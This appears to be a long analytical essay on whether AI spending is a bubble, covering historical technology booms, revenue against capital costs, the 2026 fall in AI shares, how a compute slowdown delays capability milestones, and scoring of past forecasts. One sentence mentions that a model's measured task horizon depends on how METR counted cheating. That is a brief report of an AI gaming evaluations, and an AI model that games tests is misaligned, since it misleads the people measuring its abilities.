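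### Perez's sequence

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez divides economic history since 1771 into five technological surges, each lasting around half a century. During "installation", financiers pay for the new infrastructure and end up speculating. A crash follows, and then "deployment", when the technology spreads widely and most people benefit. Investors like this theory because it allows them to see an AI crash as a step towards success.

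Perez's theory rests on five cases, and its dates have to be adjusted to fit them. Electricity belongs to her third surge, whose deployment ended around the First World War, but factories made their largest gains from it in the 1920s, which she counts as the speculative phase of the next surge, in cars and mass production. The fifth surge, in computing, had crashes in both 2000 and 2008, with no clear golden age after either. The theory predicts a crash before deployment if AI is the start of a sixth surge, but continued deployment if AI is a late product of the fifth. EconoFact's weaker claim, that earlier waves of technology had busts even when the technology became essential, is much easier to defend.

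### Technologies with and without bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch looked for the causes of bubbles in *Bubbles and Crashes* by comparing technologies that had one with technologies that didn't. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and tested their conclusions on 30 newer ones. They call a rise and fall in prices a bubble only if a popular story about the technology drew in many inexperienced investors. Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew which business would make money from the invention, and when investors could buy shares in companies that focused almost entirely on it.

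Not all important technologies had booms. Radio had one, television and the telephone had milder ones, and insulin, the laser and polyester had none. Electric arc lighting had a bubble in London in 1882 but not in Cleveland, where the same system had been on show since 1879. The difference came from how the shares were held and traded. In Cleveland, a few wealthy local businessmen financed the system and rarely sold their shares, whereas London's stock exchange let small investors trade on two weeks' credit.

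By this reasoning, AI became more prone to a bubble in November, when Anthropic's listing let the public buy shares in a large company that works only on AI. Until then, most people could only buy shares in AI's suppliers or in large companies that also had other businesses.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in about three-quarters of cases. The paper's publisher, INFORMS, suggests that innovating companies may benefit from a bubble because they can raise money on better terms while it lasts.

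Neither sample shows how often a boom is a false alarm. Both begin with innovations that historians already considered major, so they show how often important technologies attract speculation. To estimate how often technologies that attract speculation become important, a forecaster would need a sample that also includes the failures. If unimportant technologies have bubbles half as often as important ones, a forecaster who gives a technology a 50% chance of being important should raise that to 67% after seeing a bubble. If both kinds have bubbles equally often, the estimate should stay at 50%.

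### What follows a sharp rise in share prices

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this problem by selecting on price alone. They found every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. There were 40, and in 21 of them the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years. The chance of such a crash was 20% after shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150 points.

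Even so, investors who bought after the sharp rises earned about the same as the market on average, because some industries kept climbing. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. In the industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked six months after the industry met the test.

Crashes were more likely when prices became more volatile, when their rise accelerated, when newer firms outperformed older ones and when companies issued a lot of new shares. Sales growth did not help predict which American industries would crash, though it had some predictive power abroad. Fast-growing AI revenue is therefore not much protection against a fall in AI shares.

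The sample is effectively smaller than 40 cases, because four are parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s and several others belong to the boom of 1929. A crash is also weak evidence about whether the technology worked. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that the share price of the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in September 1929 to $15 in 1932, but radio continued to spread.

### Three technologies that disappointed

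AI had its own boom in the 1980s. Companies bought "expert systems", programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as thousands of if-then rules, and by 1985 they were spending about $1 billion a year on AI. The rules were expensive to update and failed on unfamiliar cases, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Japan's government spent more than $400 million from 1982 to 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could reason, converse and translate. It produced prototypes that Japanese computer makers did not want. Computers can now do all three, but they learned to from data, a method the project had not backed. These sums were tiny compared with the roughly $2 billion a day that the five hyperscalers are expected to spend this year. Still, the case shows that funders can back the wrong method for an achievable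 goal, which LeCun and other critics of language models fear is happening again.

Self-driving cars arrived later than predicted. In 2016 Lyft's president predicted that they would provide most of the company's rides within five years. By 2022 the industry had spent about $100 billion, according to a McKinsey estimate, and had little to sell. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* (2019), Goldfarb said a bubble was forming in self-driving and cited the head of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, who doubted that the cars would ever work in all conditions. But Waymo provided about 15 million rides in 2025 and raised another $16 billion in February 2026. It is now a working business, though Uber's drivers provide billions of rides a year. A forecaster who dismissed the technology in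 2022 would have been as wrong as Lyft's president was in 2016.

The metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets, has done worst. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment, but few people used the virtual worlds. The division responsible for the metaverse lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's jobs and moved money towards wearable devices such as smart glasses.

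These three cases were chosen because they disappointed, so they are no more a fair sample than railways are. They do show that one determined company can sustain tens of billions of dollars of spending without much demand. Unlike the metaverse, AI has customers who pay over $100 billion a year.

### Will AI spread faster?

AI needs far less new equipment at the customer's end than electricity did. People use it through computers and phones they already own, and developers can improve it for everyone overnight. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 44.6% a year earlier. Three years after their first mass-market products, personal computers had reached about 20% and the internet about 30%. Unlike electric motors, AI might also do some of the reorganising itself,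 because agents can rewrite the software that a company runs on.

The first argument against is that most people use generative AI only lightly. In the same survey, workers used it for 5.7% of their working hours, close to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. Many firms have added a chatbot without changing the job, much as mill owners attached motors to old shafts. Hospitals, banks and governments also have rules, liabilities and old records that a better model does not remove.

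The share of working hours was rising quickly, however, from 4.1% nine months earlier. At that pace it would pass half in about 2030, whereas electric motors took twenty years to go from 5% to half. Nine months is a short basis for a trend, and using AI during an hour of work is not the same as having AI do the work. But this measure is much closer to what mattered for electricity than a count of people who have tried a chatbot. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of American firms using AI is harder still to interpret, because it jumped from roughly 10% to more than 15% in late 2025, when the bureau reworded its question to cover any business function.

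Evidence on whether AI has raised productivity is mixed. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the rising part of the J-curve had begun. In June, Wachter and Wachter described the boom as present "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

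One year of high productivity growth is weak evidence, because productivity also rises when firms hold back on hiring, and statisticians often revise the figures. GDP growth is even less helpful, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from what it computes. According to a calculation that Wachter and Wachter cite, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the last quarter of 2025.

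AI will probably spread faster than electricity did. It could take five years or twenty, depending mostly on whether agents become able to take over whole jobs, since firms would then have less to redesign.

### What base rate to use

A reasonable starting estimate is that a technology takes two to four decades after its first commercial use to have a large effect on national productivity. Forecasters have good reason to shorten that estimate for AI, but a decade of flat productivity wouldn't prove that AI had failed. Because the delay begins only once a useful technology exists, forecasters can't use it to predict when researchers will build AGI.

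No usable base rate exists for false alarms, because nobody has compiled a list of heavily funded technologies that includes the failures. Economists disagree even about which technologies count as successes. Some include lasers and the factory system among general-purpose technologies, while David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. The figure of about one crash for every two sharp rises is sound enough to use, but only for share prices over the following two years.

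Explosive growth has little historical support. In figures that Wachter and Wachter compile, American income per person rose 2.8-fold during the sixty years of the railway era and 2.4-fold in the fifty years after 1870, which is less than 2% a year in both periods. Japan, South Korea and China grew several times faster, but they were catching up with technology that existed elsewhere. No technology has pushed a leading economy to growth of 10% a year. That is a reason to start with a low but not negligible probability. If six past technologies had each had a one-in-five chance of producing such growth, there would still have been a 26% chance that none did.

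## Testing whether revenue can carry the spending

The railway and fibre booms ended when customers paid too little to repay the builders. A forecaster who extends today's growth in AI spending can check for the same problem by comparing the owners' yearly equipment costs with what customers pay for AI each year.

The yearly cost has two parts, because investors want a return on their money and equipment loses value as it ages:

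yearly cost of capital = (required return + depreciation) × capital stock

Wachter and Wachter assume a 15% annual return on capital and 25% annual depreciation. In their model, the five hyperscalers want $1.67 trillion of capital after the first jump in productivity, which would cost about $670 billion a year at those rates. Exponential View put all generative AI revenue in mid-2026 at close to $200 billion, about 30% of that cost.

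This compares next year's equipment with this year's sales. The Wachters' capex figures and rate of wear imply that the five firms will own about $1.4 trillion of equipment at the end of 2026 and will pass $1.67 trillion in the first half of 2027. The yearly cost at the end of 2026 is therefore closer to $570 billion.

### Chip life, returns and ordinary business

The result also depends on how long equipment lasts and what return investors accept. The returns in the table cover the range the Wachters cite.

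| Useful life of equipment | 10% return | 15% return | 25% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1,000 billion | $1,090 billion | $1,250 billion |
| 3 years | $720 billion | $810 billion | $970 billion |
| 4 years | $580 billion | $670 billion | $830 billion |
| 7 years | $410 billion | $490 billion | $660 billion |

If a third of the capital instead goes to buildings that last 20 years and the rest to equipment that lasts four, the cost at a 15% return is about $560 billion.

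Chip life also determines how much firms must spend to maintain their existing capacity. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* calculates that if chips last two years, more than four-fifths of hyperscalers' capital spending only replaces old equipment. If chips earn most of their return in three years, about $215 billion of the $650 billion projected for 2026 adds to the stock of equipment.

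Some of this equipment has nothing to do with generative AI, according to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Subtracting the $620 billion of capital that the five firms owned in 2022, as a rough allowance for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, leaves $1.05 trillion. That capital costs $420 billion a year, and current AI revenue covers nearly half of that cost. The true share may be somewhat higher, because AI also helps Google and Meta sell advertising, and that income does not count as generative AI revenue.

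But customers' payments must also cover electricity and staff, both for data centres and for the companies that build products on them. The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners estimates that hyperscalers need $500 billion of extra yearly revenue for each $1 trillion of working capital, assuming a 15% return and profit margins of about 30%. Its figures imply that customers would have to spend about twice that on AI software, since the software makers have other costs. For $1.05 trillion of capital, customers would have to pay about $1.05 trillion a year, roughly five times what they pay now.

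Other estimates of the revenue needed vary with their assumptions. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* describes a J.P. Morgan report which estimates that a return of only 10% on investment through 2030 would require $650 billion a year. IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* reports a comparison of several independent estimates by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, including one by the economist Jared Bernstein. Those estimates put the extra AI revenue that firms need at $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030, five to six times what they earn now.

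Current revenue is uncertain as well. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that published figures for the business market differed about 40-fold, from $37 billion for American demand to $1.48 trillion for a broad definition of AI worldwide. Companies' own run rates added up to $100 billion to $135 billion, but revenue that would pass an audit came to only $63 billion to $73 billion.

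A fivefold increase would take about a year and a half if revenue keeps tripling each year, and about two years if the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling. So revenue could plausibly pay for the equipment that firms will own in 2027. Revenue would have to keep growing quickly after that, because firms plan to own much more equipment in later years.

### Cahn's calculations

David Cahn has published a simpler version of this test since 2023, mostly for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In *AI’s $200B Question* (Sequoia Capital), he started with $50 billion a year of Nvidia chip sales. He doubled it to include the other costs of running the chips in a data centre, then doubled it again so that whoever used the chips could earn a 50% margin, which put the revenue needed at $200 billion. The same method gave $600 billion by June 2024, in *AI’s $600B Question* (Sequoia Capital),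 and $840 billion a year later. In July 2026, *AI’s $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) reached $1.5 trillion, which is double the roughly $750 billion that hyperscalers were expected to spend on data centres.

Each of these figures is the revenue that one year's equipment must earn over its whole life, so $1.5 trillion works out to about $375 billion a year if chips last four years. Cahn estimates that everything built since ChatGPT appeared must earn about $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime.

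Revenue has grown much faster than Cahn's requirement. In mid-2024 the requirement was at least 90 times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July 2026 it was about 14 times. Cahn acknowledges that Anthropic's growth is awe-inspiring and that coding tools offer a clearer way to earn back the investment.

Between those two calculations, Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an essay written after GPT-5's release, that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. Companies were then discussing 100 or 250 gigawatts of data centres. He thought the probability of AGI implied by spending was diverging from the one implied by scientists' reasoning. Spending was rising while prominent researchers were predicting later dates for AGI.

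The claim seems too strong. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion to build and require about $4 trillion a year to cover returns and depreciation. Doubling that to cover other costs gives $8 trillion a year, less than half of Erdil's threshold for automating all remote work. AI would still have to earn far more than any software has, but it would not have to automate all remote work. Revenue has also grown faster than Cahn expected. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $17 billion, and by the end of October 2026 it was nearly eight times as high, without AGI.

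In his essay, Cahn also thinks the boom could delay AGI, because high salaries draw students out of doctoral programmes and companies concentrate on one approach that may turn out to be wrong. If AGI needs a discovery that this approach will not produce, more spending could lead to a later date, even if revenue covered the spending.

### How companies pay for the build-out

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres from their profits, but for most of them that is no longer enough. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) each spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Of the five big spenders compared, only Microsoft did not.

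Bonds are the main source of outside money. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that hyperscalers' bond sales had already exceeded $100 billion. By autumn, AI-related companies had issued 49% of the year's new investment-grade bonds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited by IEEE Techblog.

Hyperscalers also keep some borrowing off their own accounts. A separate company borrows from private lenders and insurers, builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler. The BIS warns that banks lend to these companies too, so trouble could spread if the companies cannot refinance or if a lender calls on a hyperscaler's guarantee.

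Suppliers finance their own customers. PitchBook counted 296 venture deals by Nvidia since 2023, more than a third of them in 2026. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. That would cover about a third of a $125 billion commitment to lease such chips for five years. IEEE Techblog relays both figures from press reports, which are safer to rely on because its author used ChatGPT to help draft the article. As in the telecom boom, some of the suppliers' sales depend on their own money, so the payback test should count only what outside customers pay. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS is also concerned that companies disclose little about these deals and may pledge the same asset to several lenders.

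This source of money looks less secure than it did in the summer. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia's investment strategy, has resigned as chief executive, and a plan for Wall Street firms to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers had produced no money by mid-November.

Finally, developers sell shares. Anthropic's listing in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, enough to pay for a little over three years of that chip lease. AI shares were falling sharply at the time.

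### The autumn fall in AI shares

On October 30, the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% after a week of company results. Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the scale of AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel. On November 5, two days after American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres, the index fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

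Shares fell most at the companies that depend most on new construction. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) reported that Micron and AMD were down about 14% in trading that day and Nvidia 8%, while Microsoft was down less than 3%. CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, was heading for an 18% loss over two days. Even Microsoft and Meta fell in early trading the day after Anthropic's listing, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

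The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Technology shares fell again on December 4, and *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) linked the drop to news about Nvidia's and OpenAI's earnings.

Spending plans have changed much less than share prices. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all indicated in late October that they would keep investing. Share prices fell after that, in November, so the companies' next results, early in 2027, will be a better test of whether they will keep spending. Meta's president has said that building in the United States will be harder and that every hyperscaler is considering sites abroad.

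Analysts now expect capex to keep growing, but more slowly. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, still expects capex of more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thinks growth will peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler capex to grow 54% in 2027 and only 12% in 2028, to about $1.4 trillion.

Ives also estimates that at least 10% of planned American AI data centres will now be cancelled and that up to 20% could face long delays. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 10% of it would set the total back by less than two months, and losing 30% by about five. The 12% growth that Goldman forecasts would matter far more if it continued, because a lower growth rate lengthens the delay every year.

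### Why growth would slow even without a crash

Simple arithmetic suggests that growth in the inputs to AI progress will slow sometime between about 2028 and 2032. The largest training runs now use about $500 million of computing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the cost of the largest run will rise nearly fourfold a year. It would pass $100 billion in 2030 and reach about $420 billion in 2031, more than twice the cash that Microsoft's operations generated in its latest fiscal year. AI companies cannot keep multiplying their research staff for long either.

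If AGI has not arrived by 2030, a forecaster should expect each later year to bring less progress than the years before. Anyone who extends the current trend past 2030 therefore needs a reason to think that AI revenue will pay for further growth or that AI will do much of the research itself.

The slowdown could be large. Suppose the compute in the largest training systems grows 3.5-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, a total increase of nearly 2,000-fold. If investment then grows 10% a year and chips become 40% more cost-effective each year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Another increase of that size would take more than 17 years instead of six. Spending would probably not follow this smooth path. It might fall sharply in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level.

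### From slower compute to later dates

Whitfill and colleagues convert a slowdown in compute into a delay in capability. They begin by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that improvements get harder to find. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too:

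growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

λ measures how much experiments contribute, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

where k is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Compute appears twice in this result because it trains the models and also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so k must have stayed constant over those years. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

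Whitfill and colleagues checked whether k is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single value of k explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, so k may fall as compute grows, which would make the delays longer.

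OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under that projection, the formula implies that models will reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years at 80% reliability, because models reach that level later and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

The same method gives a rough estimate of a slump's effect. In OpenAI's data, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. The table assumes that spending slows at the start of 2028 and that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. The last column shows when models would reach a milestone that the old trend puts at the start of 2030.

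| Spending from 2028 | Growth in compute | Horizon doubles every | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 2030 |
| Grows 12% a year | 1.5-fold a year | 22 months | 2034 |
| Halves, then grows 12% a year | 1.5-fold a year after the fall | 22 months after the fall | 2036 |
| Stays flat | 1.3-fold a year | 32 months | 2037 |

Permanently slowing the growth of spending to 12% delays the milestone by four years, while a single crash that halves spending delays it by about two.

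A slump in 2028 would mainly affect milestones that are later and more demanding than a one-month time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours or 71 hours in June 2026, depending on how METR counted cheating. A month of work is about 167 hours, so models would reach a one-month horizon between spring 2027 and autumn 2028 at the old pace. METR considers neither measurement robust, but Whitfill and colleagues' date of 2033 for this milestone now looks too late.

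The table is too pessimistic if people or AI agents can improve algorithms without much extra compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues' formula excludes. Frontier developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips for a few years, which would let their compute keep growing quickly after growth in total spending slows.

Some tests would hide a slowdown. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum score. A developer whose budget keeps growing can stay ahead on measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete. After a slump, ordinary benchmark scores could therefore keep rising towards 100% while progress towards longer tasks fell far behind the old trend.

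### Who could keep paying

Rich companies and governments could keep spending after other investors stopped. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year, slightly more than the roughly $170 billion it expects to spend on capex in 2026. Microsoft could sustain that spending without borrowing, but it could not keep doubling it. A severe crash might make borrowing harder for everyone. The BIS has warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

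A government could afford frontier research for a while. In the middle estimate above, spending in 2026 buys about 3 gigawatts of capacity for training and research at the leading developers. At the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025, that costs about $39 billion a year, or 4% of American defence spending. But if compute kept growing at its old rate, the bill would pass $600 billion after three years. Political support is also uncertain. West (2026) testified to the Senate's banking committee that a bailout of the industry was arguably already under way, and urged Congress to stop it.

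Some investors think the AI boom would last longer if the build-out slowed. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the new constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Slower construction would give revenue time to catch up with spending and make a crash less likely. But it would also delay AGI if progress depends on compute as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

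Existing chips would also keep working if their owners went bankrupt. If the leading developers doubled their compute by renting those chips cheaply, they would gain about seven months of progress at the old rate. But the extra capacity would be gone in less than two and a half years unless someone paid to replace it.

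## Scoring the two kinds of forecast so far

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say which forecasters had the right date. But many of them also made shorter-term predictions, such as how much companies would spend in 2026 or how well models would do on a test by the end of 2025. The dates for most of these predictions have now passed.

### How to score an unfinished forecast

The forecaster has to choose a measure, a date and a source for the answer before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose someone predicted that Anthropic's run rate would be $50 billion in "mid-2026". It was about $30 billion in early April and $65 billion at the end of July. The prediction would be much too high if scored against the April figure and too low if scored against the July one.

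Ratios are the fairest measure of error for anything that grows exponentially. If the true figure is $100 billion, forecasts of $50 billion and $200 billion are equally wrong, because each is off by a factor of two. Ratios also convert into time. If revenue grows fourfold a year, an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth.

Probabilities need a different measure, usually the Brier score. It is the average of the squared gaps between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened scores 0.09. Saying 50% every time requires no knowledge and scores 0.25, and any score above that is worse.

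### Forecasts of spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computing power it would need and when a developer could afford that much. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at about $500 million. Costs have been rising nearly fourfold a year, so her assumption was about six months early.

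Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published more detailed figures in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected worldwide AI investment to roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026. The hyperscalers' forecast spending for 2026 is $600 billion after subtracting a rough allowance for ordinary business, and Cahn estimates about $750 billion from Nvidia's sales. On these estimates, investment is three to seven months ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

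He also predicted that the largest training cluster in about 2026 would have the computing power of a million H100 chips, draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. His prediction was very good for a two-year forecast of something that had grown tenfold every two years.

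Spending may be easier to forecast than most things in AI because companies commit to it early. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner already cited reports of gigawatt sites and of a $100 billion cluster planned for 2028.

### Forecasts of revenue

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was less accurate. OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and he extrapolated that six-month doubling to $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. He expected a company like Google or Microsoft to reach the $100 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and the highest that any AI developer had reported by the end of July 2026 was Anthropic's $65 billion. At its recent pace, Anthropic will pass $100 billion around the turn of the year, about six months later than he forecast.

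*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), whose author used Claude to help gather the evidence, also found investment ahead of Aschenbrenner's path and revenue behind it. The review is dated June 2026 but puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $19 billion to $20 billion, while Fortune (2026) gives $47 billion for May. Its conclusions were right, but its old figures made the revenue shortfall look much larger than it was.

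In February 2026 Epoch AI projected when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's. It fitted a steady growth rate to each company's reported figures, 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. The two lines crossed in August at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date from February 2026 to April 2027. A second version allowed for a slowdown in Anthropic's growth since July 2025 and put the crossing in December. The statistical evidence was about seven to one in favour of the second version.

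Anthropic announced in April that its revenue run-rate had passed $30 billion, when OpenAI was earning about $24 billion a year, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026). The simple projection therefore had Anthropic overtaking OpenAI four months too late, and the statistically better one eight months too late.

The date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI is uncertain because the two companies book sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion at the end of September, so the two were about level then by that method. Epoch AI was projecting the reported figures, so its forecast should be scored against April, but autumn is the better date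 for judging which company sells more AI.

The companies' own forecasts were lower. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth or less. From their run rates at the end of 2025, that growth would bring OpenAI to $46 billion and Anthropic to at most $36 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was at $50 billion at the end of November, so its budget was nearly right. Anthropic had already reached $81 billion in October. Its forecast was also too low when measured by whole-year revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter. Adding the next two quarters brings the total to about $33 billion, compared with probably about $5 billion in all of 2025.

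Extending Epoch AI's two lines to the end of October gives roughly $70 billion for Anthropic and $56 billion for OpenAI, a total within 5% of the actual $131 billion. Part of that accuracy is luck, because one line was too low and the other too high. Still, extending the lines gave a much better forecast than Anthropic's management did. Management had a reason to be cautious, because a company can go bankrupt if it orders computing power for customers who never come.

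In April 2025, Erdil wrote for Epoch AI that he expected revenue growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling. If OpenAI and Anthropic had followed that rule from the start of 2025, their combined run rate would have been about $28 billion in August 2026, but it was $105 billion. Growth sped up instead, and You and Bye call the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing".

However, Erdil mainly tracked Nvidia's revenue, and his forecast for that has done better. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Adding $20 billion to the annual rate every quarter, as Nvidia had been, would bring it to about $290 billion by the end of 2026, while doubling it every year would bring it to more than $500 billion. Cahn's estimate implies about $375 billion, between the two, as Erdil expected. Growth at the AI developers may also have begun to slow since August, so his long-range forecast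 is still undecided.

### Surveys and forecasting sites

The best-known research-based forecasts can't be scored this way because their dates are decades away, but forecasters can examine how the answers have changed. Sarma and colleagues report that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Forecasts on the website Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, although a February 2026 forecast had a median of 2033.

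People who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because they should already have made any change they could predict. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that researchers had been reacting too slowly. One large surprise could produce the same pattern, though, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more believable because several methods show it. But the methods are not fully independent, since survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters saw the same products appear.

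The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways, later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026.

### The view that AI needs a new idea

Some researchers give late dates because they think current methods lack something that more computing won't supply. LeCun suggests that the missing pieces are a model of the world and the ability to plan. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to take about a decade. When asked in October 2025 what was holding back coding agents, he answered "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, which helped write the timeline forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did.

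There are good reasons to hold this view. Models need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, and they don't get better at a job by doing it for six months, as a new employee would. Developers test them mostly on tasks with clear instructions and quick feedback. Scores on such tests could keep rising for years without much progress on work whose answers can't be checked immediately. If further progress requires an idea nobody has had yet, forecasters couldn't use trends in capital spending or benchmark scores to tell when someone will have it.

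Scoring this view requires a task and a deadline, because a forecast of "about a decade" can't fail before 2035. Cotra's forecasts for 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, were more specific. She listed five things that AI would still be unable to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction failed in October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. OpenAI describes the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

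She was right that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that two Chinese companies' systems had perfect scores.

Commercial results also count against some sceptics. At least one critic of *AI 2027* doubted that agents would become reliable enough by 2026 to triple developers' revenue, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate more than quadrupled between the start of the year and the end of October.

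These results rule out the strong version of the view, that today's methods can't produce original research or agents that businesses will pay for. A narrower version could still be true. Developers get a clear training signal when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but most management, laboratory work and choice of research projects offers nothing similar. AI may still need a new idea to do that work, or to learn on the job. But sceptics who have had to narrow their claim this much should also be less confident in it.

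Forecasters can be right that AI lacks something and still have little idea how soon it will arrive. In late 2024 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 2%. About a week after Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and the best score rose to 24%. Anyone who had said that hard mathematics needed a new technique would have been more or less right, but a laboratory already had that technique.

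### People who forecast both

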